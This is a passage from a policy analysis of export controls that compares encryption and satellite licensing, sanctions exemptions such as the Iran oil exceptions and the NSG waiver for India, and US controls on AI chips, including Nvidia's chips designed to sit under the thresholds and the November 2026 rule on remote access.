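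Any company could apply on the same published terms, so this was an open deal in Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues' sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration was also trying to influence which products Americans used at home, since most companies did not want to make one version for export and another for domestic sale. Companies and consumer groups objected to this pressure. In December 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the business plans and the six-monthly reviews.

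By then the licensing system was also being challenged in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he would need one to export his academic paper, his source code (the program's text as programmers write it) or his instructions in English. He sued. A district court ruled for him in 1996, and again in 1997 after the transfer to the Commerce Department. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld his victory by two votes to one.

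The majority treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, meaning that the government forbids speech until an official permits it. American courts accept such a system only if decisions have a short, fixed time limit, a judge can review them quickly, and the censor has to go to court and prove its case. Encryption licensing failed these tests. Officials asked only whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges thought gave them "boundless discretion". The 90-day limit on licensing decisions did not bind the President, who could delay a case referred to him indefinitely. The judges also cited evidence that people in the field were censoring themselves for fear of harming their next application.

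The opinion is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. It is also unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to the loosening of controls that followed. The White House announced a much looser policy in September 1999, four months after the ruling, but software companies had been pressing for one for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* attributes further loosening of the draft rules to criticism from companies, privacy groups and supporters of the internet.

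The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), effective 14 January, let companies export encryption of any key length to any non-government buyer after one technical review. They could ship if the bureau had not objected within 30 days of a complete request. Widely sold "retail" products could also go to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online, roughly what Bernstein had wanted to do, after emailing the bureau its web address. The rule kept the bans on exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea. In October the bureau dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

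The government gave up most of its power to refuse but kept the reviews, so it could still see what companies were building. It could have had the same information in 1992 without deciding cases one at a time.

### Satellites

After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States barred satellite exports to China unless the President waived the sanction. American satellite makers wanted to launch their satellites on Chinese rockets. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology updated in October 2003, explains that this was sensitive because China's Long March rockets and intercontinental missiles shared boosters, so advice about one could improve the other.

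On 15 February 1996 a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed a satellite that the American company Loral had built. According to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999), insurers insisted on an independent review of China's investigation, and a Loral vice-president chaired the review. He recruited engineers from Loral and Hughes, another satellite maker. They met in California and then in Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technical staff without US monitors, and gave China a report before consulting the State Department's licensing officials. Loral had believed the review needed no licence. It told the government in May, after its executives found out about the report.

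In February 1998 Clinton signed a waiver for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, while the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation of the earlier episode. Press reports alleged that he had done so despite "strong opposition" from Justice. They also alleged that politics had influenced the decision, since Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. Loral replied that nobody had requested or extended political favours, and that Schwartz was not personally involved.

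A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox examined the technical help that Hughes and Loral gave China after failed launches in 1992, 1995 and 1996. It concluded that the companies had provided missile design information and know-how without the legally required licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee also recorded that Chinese engineers changed their explanation of the 1996 crash after receiving the report of the companies' review, and that the Defense Department thought the review had "very likely" led them to the true fault.

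Loral maintained that its staff had acted in good faith and that the Chinese had found the fault, a bad solder joint, themselves. *House Panel Accuses Two Satellite Makers of Aiding Chinese* (Salt Lake Tribune, 1999) reports the companies' complaint that the committee was ignoring contrary evidence. China later reported 27 consecutive successful launches through 2002. That record fits the committee's account, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from American advice. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing agreed to pay $32 million in 2003. Lockheed Martin had settled a separate case for $13 million in 2000.

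The settlements concerned exports, and prosecutors never charged Schwartz over his donations. A large donation followed by a favourable decision is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the donation bought the decision.

Congress returned satellite licensing from the Commerce Department, which had held it since 1996, to the State Department before the Cox Committee approved its report. CISAC's *The Cox Committee Report* dates the committee's creation to June 1998. Congress had passed the licensing law by October, and the committee's members approved their report on 30 December.

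A narrower remedy was available. In 1996 Loral thought it could review a crash without a licence, and the licence for Chinasat-8 had closed that gap by requiring separate permission for any new failure investigation. The statute instead put commercial satellites on the Munitions List whatever their destination, so a sale to a NATO ally became an arms export. Officials could not relax the requirement themselves because it was in a statute. Congress did not let the President take satellites off the list until January 2013, and it kept the ban on sending them to China. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control the following year.

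American satellite makers blamed the statute for their falling share of the world market, and European competitors did advertise satellites that needed no American licences because they contained no American parts. The size of the statute's effect is still disputed, because the telecommunications industry slumped soon after the law took effect and European makers were becoming stronger anyway. Lost sales are also hard to count, as the National Research Council found with encryption, because customers who never invite an American firm to bid seldom explain why.

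### The three compared with each other and with AI

The computer threshold was the easiest of these controls to change, although rules have a reputation for being rigid. Presidents announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002. Encryption policy took more than seven years to move from the 40-bit agreement to the rule of January 2000, and satellites stayed on the Munitions List for about 15 years. Officials reduced the work of rewriting the computer threshold by skipping much of the study that a new rule usually needs.

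A government can lose its discretion even if no one proves that it abused it, as happened with satellites. Clinton may have had sound reasons for the Chinasat-8 waiver. But a waiver rests on a judgement about the national interest that outsiders cannot check, so the White House could not easily show that it would have given the same waiver to a firm whose chairman had donated less. A published test for granting waivers would have helped, and might have spared the industry a much cruder law.

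Clustering computers was a way around the old MTOPS limits, which applied to single machines, but AI developers routinely link thousands of chips as part of normal use. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing addresses part of this problem by counting all the computing power that a customer can reach.

Encryption is easier to assess than an AI model. If a program is otherwise well designed, the length of its key is a fairly exact measure of how hard it is to break, and a reviewer can check that within 30 days. AI models have no such measure, and a model may have dangerous abilities that even its developer has not found. A mistake with encryption also did less harm than one with AI could. Allowing strong encryption to spread gradually reduced the intelligence the government could collect, but it protected a great many ordinary users. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for model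 weights, since the Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that programmers read source code to understand ideas, and nobody reads weights that way.

Satellites are easier to contain than published model weights. A waiver for one launch did not give the rest of the world access to the satellite, and Defense Department monitors could attend the launch. Satellite waivers were also public enough for the Congressional Research Service to print a table of them. "Is informed" letters to AI companies are not public, so Congress and the press may never learn of a decision as questionable as the one on Chinasat-8.

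## What do exemptions do to sanctions and non-proliferation rules?

An exemption lets one party do what a rule still forbids for everyone else. The Chinasat-8 waiver was one, and sanctions and non-proliferation agreements contain many more. Defenders of exemptions usually argue that governments can keep political support for a strict rule only if they can relax it in the hardest cases, while critics usually object that each exemption encourages others to ask for one.

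### Licences, waivers and who can see them

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most US sanctions and can grant two kinds of licence. General licences cover whole categories of transaction, according to OFAC's FAQ, while specific licences go to individual applicants case by case. Only general licences have public terms. CustomsMobile's *§ 583.308*, a copy of one set of sanctions regulations, defines a specific licence as one whose terms are not set out in those regulations or on OFAC's website, so a competitor may never learn that it exists.

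Legislation sometimes restricts OFAC's power to license, and relief must then come from a waiver or exception in the statute. These usually require the President to make a formal finding, and they often expire after a set time. For example, the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 penalised foreign companies that invested in Iran's oil and gas, but the President could waive the penalties if he certified that doing so was "important" to the national interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2015) records that Congress later changed "important" to "necessary", and then to "essential to the national security interests" of the United States.

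The first use of this waiver affected more than the companies that received it. In September 1997 Total of France, Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia signed a $2 billion contract to develop an Iranian gas field. The European Union, which opposed the Act, had promised that April not to complain to the World Trade Organization in exchange for an eventual waiver. In May 1998 the Clinton administration found that the three companies had violated the Act but waived the penalties. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright indicated that similar projects by EU firms would also escape penalties if the EU kept cooperating against Iranian terrorism and weapons programmes. The United States did not penalise any company under the Act until September 2010.

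Outsiders could see little of this. The State Department's reports to Congress did not say which foreign companies it was still investigating. The Act also required it to publish suspect deals in the Federal Register, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the department had not done so.

### The Iranian oil exceptions

A later law, section 1245 of a defence act signed on 31 December 2011, offered foreign governments a more precise deal. Under it, foreign banks could lose access to the US banking system if they handled significant transactions with Iran's central bank, through which buyers paid for Iranian oil. A senior Treasury official had warned the Senate that this could raise oil prices and so benefit Iran.

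Congress included two safeguards. The oil sanctions would apply only if the President found that the rest of the world could supply enough oil. If a country had "significantly reduced" its oil purchases from Iran, its banks were exempt for 180 days. To renew the exemption, the country had to cut its purchases again. The exemption covered all of the banks' dealings with Iran's central bank, including those unrelated to oil.

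The law did not define "significantly", so the test was a standard. A group of senators proposed a cut of 18 percent, measured by the total price paid, and officials said they had largely adopted that figure. But the statute, in the copy OFAC publishes, refers to the volume of crude oil. A buyer who negotiates an 18 percent discount would meet the senators' measure without importing any less oil.

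The State Department announced the first 11 exceptions on 20 March 2012. Ten went to EU members, which had agreed to stop buying by July, and one went to Japan, which had cut its imports by 15 to 22 percent in the second half of 2011, depending on the data source. In the State Department's *Implementation of Section 1245 of the 2012 NDAA* (2012), a transcript of that day's briefing, an official called these cases a "benchmark" for other buyers but withheld Japan's plans as commercially protected information. A reporter suggested that Japan's cut must then be the minimum for countries that had not just suffered a disaster like Fukushima, and the moderator moved on to the last question.

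Seven more buyers, including India, South Korea and Turkey, received exceptions in June. China and Singapore got theirs on 28 June, the day the oil sanctions took effect. Singapore had stopped importing Iranian oil in May, but China's case was weaker. According to the White House's *Background Press Briefing Via Teleconference on Iran Sanctions* (2012), officials relied on a 25 percent year-on-year fall in China's imports between January and May and on a statement posted on a Chinese energy website the day before. When reporters asked whether a price dispute between China and Iran had caused the fall, an official declined to speculate. Another reporter asked whether Washington had ever refused a request. The officials did not answer, but named the 20 economies that had received exceptions, which included every significant buyer.

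Refusing China an exception would have meant cutting Chinese banks off from the dollar, which would have hurt the United States considerably. This resembles the problem Kydland and Prescott described, in which a government makes a threat that it would rather not carry out. Granting the exception let Washington claim partial success instead.

The Congressional Research Service estimated how much each buyer's imports had fallen by early 2014.

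| Buyer | 2011 (barrels a day) | From early 2014 (barrels a day) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 600,000 | Negligible | Nearly all |
| China | 550,000 | 410,000 | 25% |
| Japan | 325,000 | 190,000 | 42% |
| India | 320,000 | 190,000 | 41% |
| South Korea | 230,000 | 130,000 | 43% |
| Turkey | 200,000 | 120,000 | 40% |
| All buyers | 2.5 million | 1.06 million | 58% |

China's imports were 25 percent below their 2011 level, about the cut that had earned it the first exception. It had needed at least two renewals since then, each supposedly requiring a further significant reduction. Two more cuts of 18 percent would have brought its imports to about 275,000 barrels a day. The estimates are rough and oil shipments fluctuate, so China may have made cuts that these averages miss. Japan's continuing cuts are easier to see. The Iran Primer (2013) reports that Japan's imports in June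 2013 were 38.1 percent lower than a year earlier.

Even with this uneven treatment, Iran's sales fell by more than half. The exceptions don't explain the whole fall, since about two-fifths of it came from the European Union, which had imposed its own embargo. But buyers' behaviour when the pressure stopped suggests that the US law mattered. President Obama suspended the requirement to keep cutting purchases under an interim nuclear agreement in January 2014, and waived the provision under the full agreement two years later. Iran's exports quickly returned to 2.5 million barrels a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Oil Sanctions Exceptions Ended* (2019).

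### Eight exemptions, then none

President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018. In July, Brian Hook, a State Department official, said three times in one briefing that the United States was not "looking" to make exceptions to its oil sanctions. But he also left room for them "on a case-by-case basis", according to Bloomberg's *State Department Leaves Door Open to Iran Oil Import Exemptions* (2018). The sanctions returned in November, and eight buyers received exemptions: China, India, Italy, Greece, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey.

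Officials gave several reasons for the exceptions. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited cuts in purchases and "cooperation on many other fronts", as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump administration imposes new oil, other sanctions against Iran* (2018). Hook told reporters the following April that the administration had granted them "to avoid a spike in the price of oil", according to Reuters (2019). The statute made reduced purchases the test for each country and did not mention cooperation on other matters. Reuters' *U.S. Envoy Aims To End Iran Oil Exports Without Price Spike* (2018) describes the terms as confidential bilateral deals. Hook said the administration had a target for reducing Iran's exports over the next six months but would not reveal it.

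In 2012 a country buying Iranian oil could at least use Japan's example and the senators' figure of 18 percent as a guide, but in 2018 it had to find out privately what Washington wanted. The pressure group United Against Nuclear Iran said the administration had "caved". Pompeo answered that some countries needed "a little bit more time" to stop buying, as Brody reports in *Pompeo defends temporary waivers granted for Iran oil buying*.

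The exceptions did turn out to be temporary. By the end of March 2019 Iran was selling about 1.1 million barrels a day, and Taiwan, Greece and Italy had stopped buying. On 22 April Pompeo announced that no exception would continue beyond 2 May. Some buyers had expected another 180 days but got ten days' notice. Brent crude rose 3 percent that day to $74.31 a barrel, according to The Iran Primer. When reporters asked whether countries still taking delivery of Iranian oil on 3 May would face sanctions, Hook would not add to what Pompeo had said.

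Hook explained that the oil market had been "tight and fragile" in November but was now well supplied. So the administration ended the exceptions when doing so was easier than it would have been during a shortage. Ending them did not stop the trade for good. Chinese officials said they would keep buying, and in December 2021, with no exceptions in force, Iran was again selling an estimated 1.1 million barrels a day, more than half of it to China.

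### Waivers for Russian energy

In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Lukoil, one of Russia's largest oil companies, which also owned refineries and filling stations abroad. Buyers needed permission even to negotiate for those foreign assets. OFAC's *General License No. 131J* (2026), issued on 18 September, let anyone negotiate and sign a contract until 22 October, as long as the contract made the sale conditional on separate OFAC authorisation. It also banned transfers of money to Russia.

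The licence combines both kinds of permission. The terms for negotiating are public and the same for every bidder, but OFAC decides later which bidder may complete a purchase. The letter J marks the licence's tenth reissue, which came 29 days after OFAC signed the previous version. Another extension in November moved the deadline to 19 December, according to Ведомости's *США снова продлили лицензию для продажи зарубежных активов «Лукойла»* (2026). Short deadlines give Treasury regular chances to stop the process, though after ten reissues bidders have good reason to expect another.

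Hungary's exemption works differently because it benefits a particular buyer. The Hungarian oil company MOL imports Russian crude through the Druzhba pipeline, and US guidance allowed it to keep dealing with Lukoil until 21 November 2026. In October Prime Minister Péter Magyar's government asked for at least another year, according to Ведомости's *Мадьяр призвал США продлить исключение Венгрии из санкций на покупку нефти* (2026). It received an extension until 19 March 2027, according to Budapest Business Journal's *U.S. Extends Guidance on Hungary's Russian Oil Imports Until March 2027* (2026). By the next day it was already seeking relief beyond March, according to Гордеев (2026), in *Венгрия добивается от США нового продления исключения из антироссийских санкций по энергетике*.

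The deals must not involve US companies, US banks or other parties under sanctions, according to Vesti.az's *США продлили для Венгрии исключения из санкций на российские нефть и газ* (2026). None of these reported terms requires Hungary to buy less Russian oil. The 2012 law required importers to show progress in cutting their purchases at each renewal, whereas Hungary could in principle request renewal for the same volume.

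General licences can be political too. On 9 October 2026 OFAC issued one for diesel of Russian origin. In *October 9, 2026*, a post on a specialist blog, Mr. Sanctions (2026) pointed out that the licence covered imports into the United States and would expire after the congressional elections, then less than four weeks away. The blogger inferred that high diesel prices at home had outweighed the aim of denying Russia dollars. The timing is consistent with that inference but doesn't prove it, since an administration might reasonably want to relieve a fuel shortage at any time. Because the licence was public, the blogger could raise the question on the day it appeared.

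### Exemptions in supplier clubs

The United States can grant exemptions from its own sanctions without other countries' agreement. A supplier club is a group of exporting countries that agree to restrict the same goods, so an exemption for one customer also affects what the other members can sell.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which kept lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries. A member could request an exception to sell a listed item, and a single objection could block it. This protected the strictest members, but it also gave governments that expected to make their own requests a reason to be lenient towards others'. Exceptions let members treat communist countries differently without rewriting the whole list. After the Soviet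 invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed its allies to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, while in the 1980s members made approvals easier for China.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its guidelines barred members from selling reactors or fuel to a country without nuclear-weapon status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless that country opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India had nuclear weapons, had never signed the treaty, and would not open its military sites. On 6 September 2008 the group adopted by consensus a US draft exempting India from this requirement (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *NSG Public Statement*, 2008).

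The Nuclear Suppliers Group set aside three paragraphs of its guidelines for India alone. Its *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India offered in return. India would continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, bring its export controls into line with the group's, and work towards a treaty ending production of the material for bombs. Members could supply only civil facilities under inspection. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) explains that members agreed to consult one another about how the arrangement worked, but they set no end date for it.

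Prime Minister Manmohan Singh called the decision to exempt India a recognition of its "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" in Outlook India's *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*. Supporters could also argue that decades of isolation had not disarmed India, and that the exemption at least brought more of its civil programme under inspection. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom argued that the exemption violated the treaty, and alleged that the United States had used "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that opposed it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's own statement mentions only an exchange of views before the consensus. Another objection was that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons.

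India did make new commitments to the group, as supporters said, but several of these formalised what it was already doing. India also kept its weapons while gaining trade that other countries had accepted full inspection to get.

The exemption also changed what India thought it was owed. In 2011 the group barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs, to countries outside the treaty. India's foreign minister, S.M. Krishna, told Parliament that the 2008 decision involved "reciprocal commitments" and that India's partners had to honour theirs, according to The Hindu. India treated the exemption as a bargain that the group could not revise alone. Pakistan asked Washington for a similar nuclear agreement and did not get one. China then supplied Pakistan with more reactors, arguing that an agreement made before China joined the group covered them.

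The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987, sets a threshold for range and payload. Under its review policy, members apply a "strong presumption" of denial to exports of missiles and drones above that threshold, but a member can still approve a sale on rare occasions without asking the others for an exemption.

The threshold became awkward as large drones became ordinary military equipment, because it was written mainly for missiles but can also cover drones. The members did not agree to change it. In 2020 the United States announced on its own that it would treat some slower drones as if they fell below the threshold, which removed the strong presumption of denial for them. In 2025 it went further and began to review exports of large drones more like exports of crewed military aircraft. These changes apply to a class of goods, so they favour no single buyer. But other members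 can reinterpret the same text to suit their own manufacturers, and the United States would find it harder to object.

### When an exemption preserves the rule

The Iranian oil exceptions of 2012 are the best evidence that exemptions can help a strict rule survive. They made the law easier for a reluctant administration to accept and let allies comply without immediately halting their imports. This evidence is not proof, because we cannot know how buyers would have responded to a law without exceptions. The Iran Sanctions Act shows that a rule's survival is a poor measure of its success. The Act remained law for the 12 years after the Total waiver, but Washington penalised no company under it in that time, although it may have deterred some investors.

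The claim that exemptions encourage others to ask for them also holds up fairly well, although such requests are not always harmful. In 2012 US officials wanted requests, and presented Japan and the European Union as models, because a country could qualify only by buying less. The condition worked like an escape clause that a country can use only by giving something up. By contrast, the Total waiver gave other European firms reason to expect the same treatment without reducing their investments, and Hungary can ask repeatedly without cutting its imports.

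An expiry date helps keep an exemption temporary, but officials can easily renew it, as the Lukoil licence shows. Conditions that tighten at each renewal do more, provided that officials enforce them against powerful countries as well as weak ones. India's exemption has conditions, but they don't tighten over time and the exemption has no expiry date. Withdrawing it would now disrupt the nuclear trade that grew up around it.

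How well this design carries over to AI depends on what a government is exempting. A government can reduce a customer's access to rented computing power every six months, just as it can require smaller oil deliveries. It can stop future chip shipments, but it cannot easily recover chips already delivered. A 180-day exemption for publishing model weights would in effect be permanent, because published weights cannot be recalled.

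## Which is easier to evade, a published chip limit or a licensing decision?

Companies can get round a control with the government's permission, through an exemption, or without it. They can do the latter lawfully, by designing a product that falls just outside the control, or unlawfully, by lying about who the buyer is. A published chip limit is easier to design around than a licensing decision, but a good lie about the buyer can defeat both.

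### Designing to the limit

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data speed threshold mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of linked chips.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. About a month later Nvidia released the A800 for Chinese customers, which did arithmetic just as fast but had a link speed of 400. In 2023 it made the same change to its newer H100 and called the result the H800. Nvidia could sell both the A800 and the H800 to China without a licence.

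BIS closed this gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule, by dropping the link-speed condition. Any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and BIS added lower thresholds for weaker chips. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each value the chip works on. Chips handle short values faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length puts both on one scale.

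The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could link many small, efficient chips that each fell under the main threshold. A chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 needed a licence if its density was at least 1.6, and a chip scoring at least 1,600 needed one if its density was at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

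296 × 8 = 2,368.

At 16 bits the H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second, which gives the same score, 2,368. That is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. The chip's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. With 32 more points the H20 would have needed a licence, because its density was well above 1.6. It would also have needed one if Nvidia had fitted the same performance onto a chip of 740 square millimetres or less.

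| Chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

A limit can still weaken the chips a company sells, even when the company designs around it. The H20's score is about 15 percent of the H800's, so the 2023 rule took away most of the raw processing power that a Chinese customer could lawfully buy in one Nvidia chip. The 2022 rule had reduced only link speed. But neither rule limited how fast a chip reads its own memory, which the H20 does faster than the H100. Memory speed often determines how quickly a trained model can answer its users, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its score.

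Precise limits also need precise definitions, because a company can gain by measuring generously. Suppose a chip scores 4,000 on 600 square millimetres of logic, a density of 6.7. If its maker could also count 200 square millimetres of memory, the density would fall to 5, though the chip would be the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) blocked this in its answers to exporters, which exclude high-bandwidth memory from the area and count every layer of stacked logic. But memory built into the logic chip itself does count, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024).

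Officials could use their discretion to restrict a chip that the published limits had missed, but they took more than a year to do so with Nvidia's H20. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to avoid the limits and still give China AI capability, she would control it the very next day. Nvidia was right to doubt the threat, and it sold the H20 in China through 2024. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, or any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Within months the government was allowing H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue.

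### Smuggling

Smugglers want chips that are over the limit, not chips like the H20, and they get them by hiding where the chips are going. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In one case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 and admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

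Other cases are still allegations. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports an indictment accusing the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. No court has ruled on the charge. Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement (Combs, 2026, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*).

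Court records give only a minimum for the number of smuggled chips, because they cover only the shipments that investigators found. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the total from press reports, other public evidence and assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported. Their estimates for 2024 ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. At $25,000 per chip, the median would be worth $3.5 billion, many times the value of the Texas case. The range is too wide to show whether the controls were leaking slightly or badly, but even the low figure is enough chips to train a large model.

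Smugglers were helped by the limits applying to some destinations and not others, not by the limits being public. Everyone in these cases knew, or allegedly knew, that the chips were restricted. A front company in a country that needed no licence only had to deceive the seller. If it had needed a licence, it would also have had to deceive several government departments and leave a written record of the lie. In *Emergency Pod*, an interview podcast (Schneider, 2026), the former White House official Chris McGuire argues for this reason that the remedy is to require licences for many more third countries. That would use discretion to support a rule, since a published list would determine who has to apply and officials would decide who gets the chips.

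### Chinese companies outside China

A rule can also fail because its text doesn't cover everything its drafters meant to control. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. Without this requirement, a Chinese technology firm could order the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary.

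This requirement fell into doubt in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that, for the most powerful chips, the rule had moved the requirement into a new worldwide licence requirement.

McGuire says that companies eventually took the text literally and told others that such sales were legal. BIS issued guidance to the contrary on Sunday 31 May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials then spent the week arguing among themselves about whether their policy had left a gap. The article says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but only a little over a year passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance.

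Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips went this way. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* repeats a guess by one anonymous *South China Morning Post* source that it was probably hundreds of thousands. This is weak evidence, especially since the article's headline applies the number to chips and its text applies it to servers, which commonly hold eight such chips each. McGuire points out that the government has no better figure, because a company that thinks it needs no licence doesn't have to report what it has shipped. A licensing system would have given officials a count even if they had approved every sale.

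In the guidance, BIS also said that genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations did not have to stop using the chips they already had "until further notice". So a company that had exploited the gap could probably keep most of what it gained.

Whether this episode counts against rules is debatable. A clear rule existed from 2023, but officials obscured it by suspending a later rule without saying which parts they meant. McGuire says a company would have had to hire a law firm to find out the policy. He is not surprised that companies found ways around regulations nobody could read.

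A similar weakness affects the Entity List, which names particular foreign companies that need a licence. A listed company can try to buy through an unlisted affiliate. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the list's restrictions to certain affiliates in September 2025, but suspended the change for a year that November (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025), reopening a route it knew buyers could use.

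Chinese firms can also try to have their own designs made abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foreign chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have specified grounds to think otherwise. McGuire warned in June 2026 that the bureau was in effect not enforcing this rule either, so a little-known firm in a third country could still place an order for a Chinese company. None of these controls stops China from making chips in its own factories with equipment it already has. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that hardware controls bring limited benefits even when officials implement them efficiently.

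### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, a Chinese company that was willing to rent chips did not need to smuggle them. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore lawfully rent chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips required a licence. The opinion was published and clear, and it made sense when few people thought of rented computing as a strategic good. It became a gap because the technology changed and BIS did not change the opinion for 17 years.

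The November 2026 rule is BIS's attempt to close it. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text. The rule took effect on 19 November and has two main parts.

Under the first part, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide more than 12,000,000 units of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The drafters seem to have had earlier evasions in mind. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share work through a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several linked buildings. The rule also covers a data centre that buys chips for an innocent purpose and later starts renting them to Chinese firms, even if its owner had no part in the original sale. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made machines, however small their share of the machine's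 value.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS can't easily seize chips in Johor or São Paulo, but it can deny their owners the next generation, which most will want.

The second part is the new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The exemption lets American cloud companies keep building in Southeast Asia without waiting for licences, and the reports should give BIS the chip count it lacked during the subsidiary episode. The exemption applies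 only to the five-country requirement, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia that rents large amounts of computing power to a Chinese firm still comes under the first part.

The rule also narrowed how chip factories can show that a customer's design is harmless. This is relevant to McGuire's warning about orders placed through third countries.

The new limits also have gaps. Because the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, a Chinese company could apparently rent slightly less than 12,000,000 units from each of several unconnected ones. This would work poorly for training a single large model, which needs its chips to exchange data constantly, but quite well for running many copies of a finished one. Similarly, a middleman who sees a list of five countries can look for a sixth. But the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened countries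 that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, describes the Secretary as having "wide discretion" over which buyers will face more safeguards. This makes the list harder to evade, provided the Secretary acts before the chips have moved.

### What a licensing official can catch

An official can refuse a buyer who meets every written rule. If a company founded three months ago, with no customers or engineers, orders 5,000 advanced servers for an empty warehouse, the order may satisfy a rule about performance and destination, but a competent official would turn it down.

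Officials deciding whether to grant a licence rely mostly on what applicants tell them. Under the January 2026 policy for certain chips bound for China, an applicant must name any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, and the customer must screen out unauthorised ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security and other agencies then decide based on the "records and information provided as part of the application process". The policy also requires laboratory tests, which make it hard to lie about a chip's performance but cannot show whether the list of users is complete.

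Officials can check a customer after delivery, if they have the staff. The Commerce Department fell behind on such inspections for exported computers two decades ago, even though those machines were rarer and larger than today's chips. Dennis reports that the agency policing the smuggling routes has a budget that is a fraction of the money involved. More applications make the problem worse, because an official with 20 files to read in a day will rely more heavily on what each applicant writes.

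Another weakness of refusals is that each one stops only one named company, and the people behind it can register another. The new company starts with a clean record unless officials connect it to the old one. A rule against exporting a chip to a whole country applies whatever the buyer is called.

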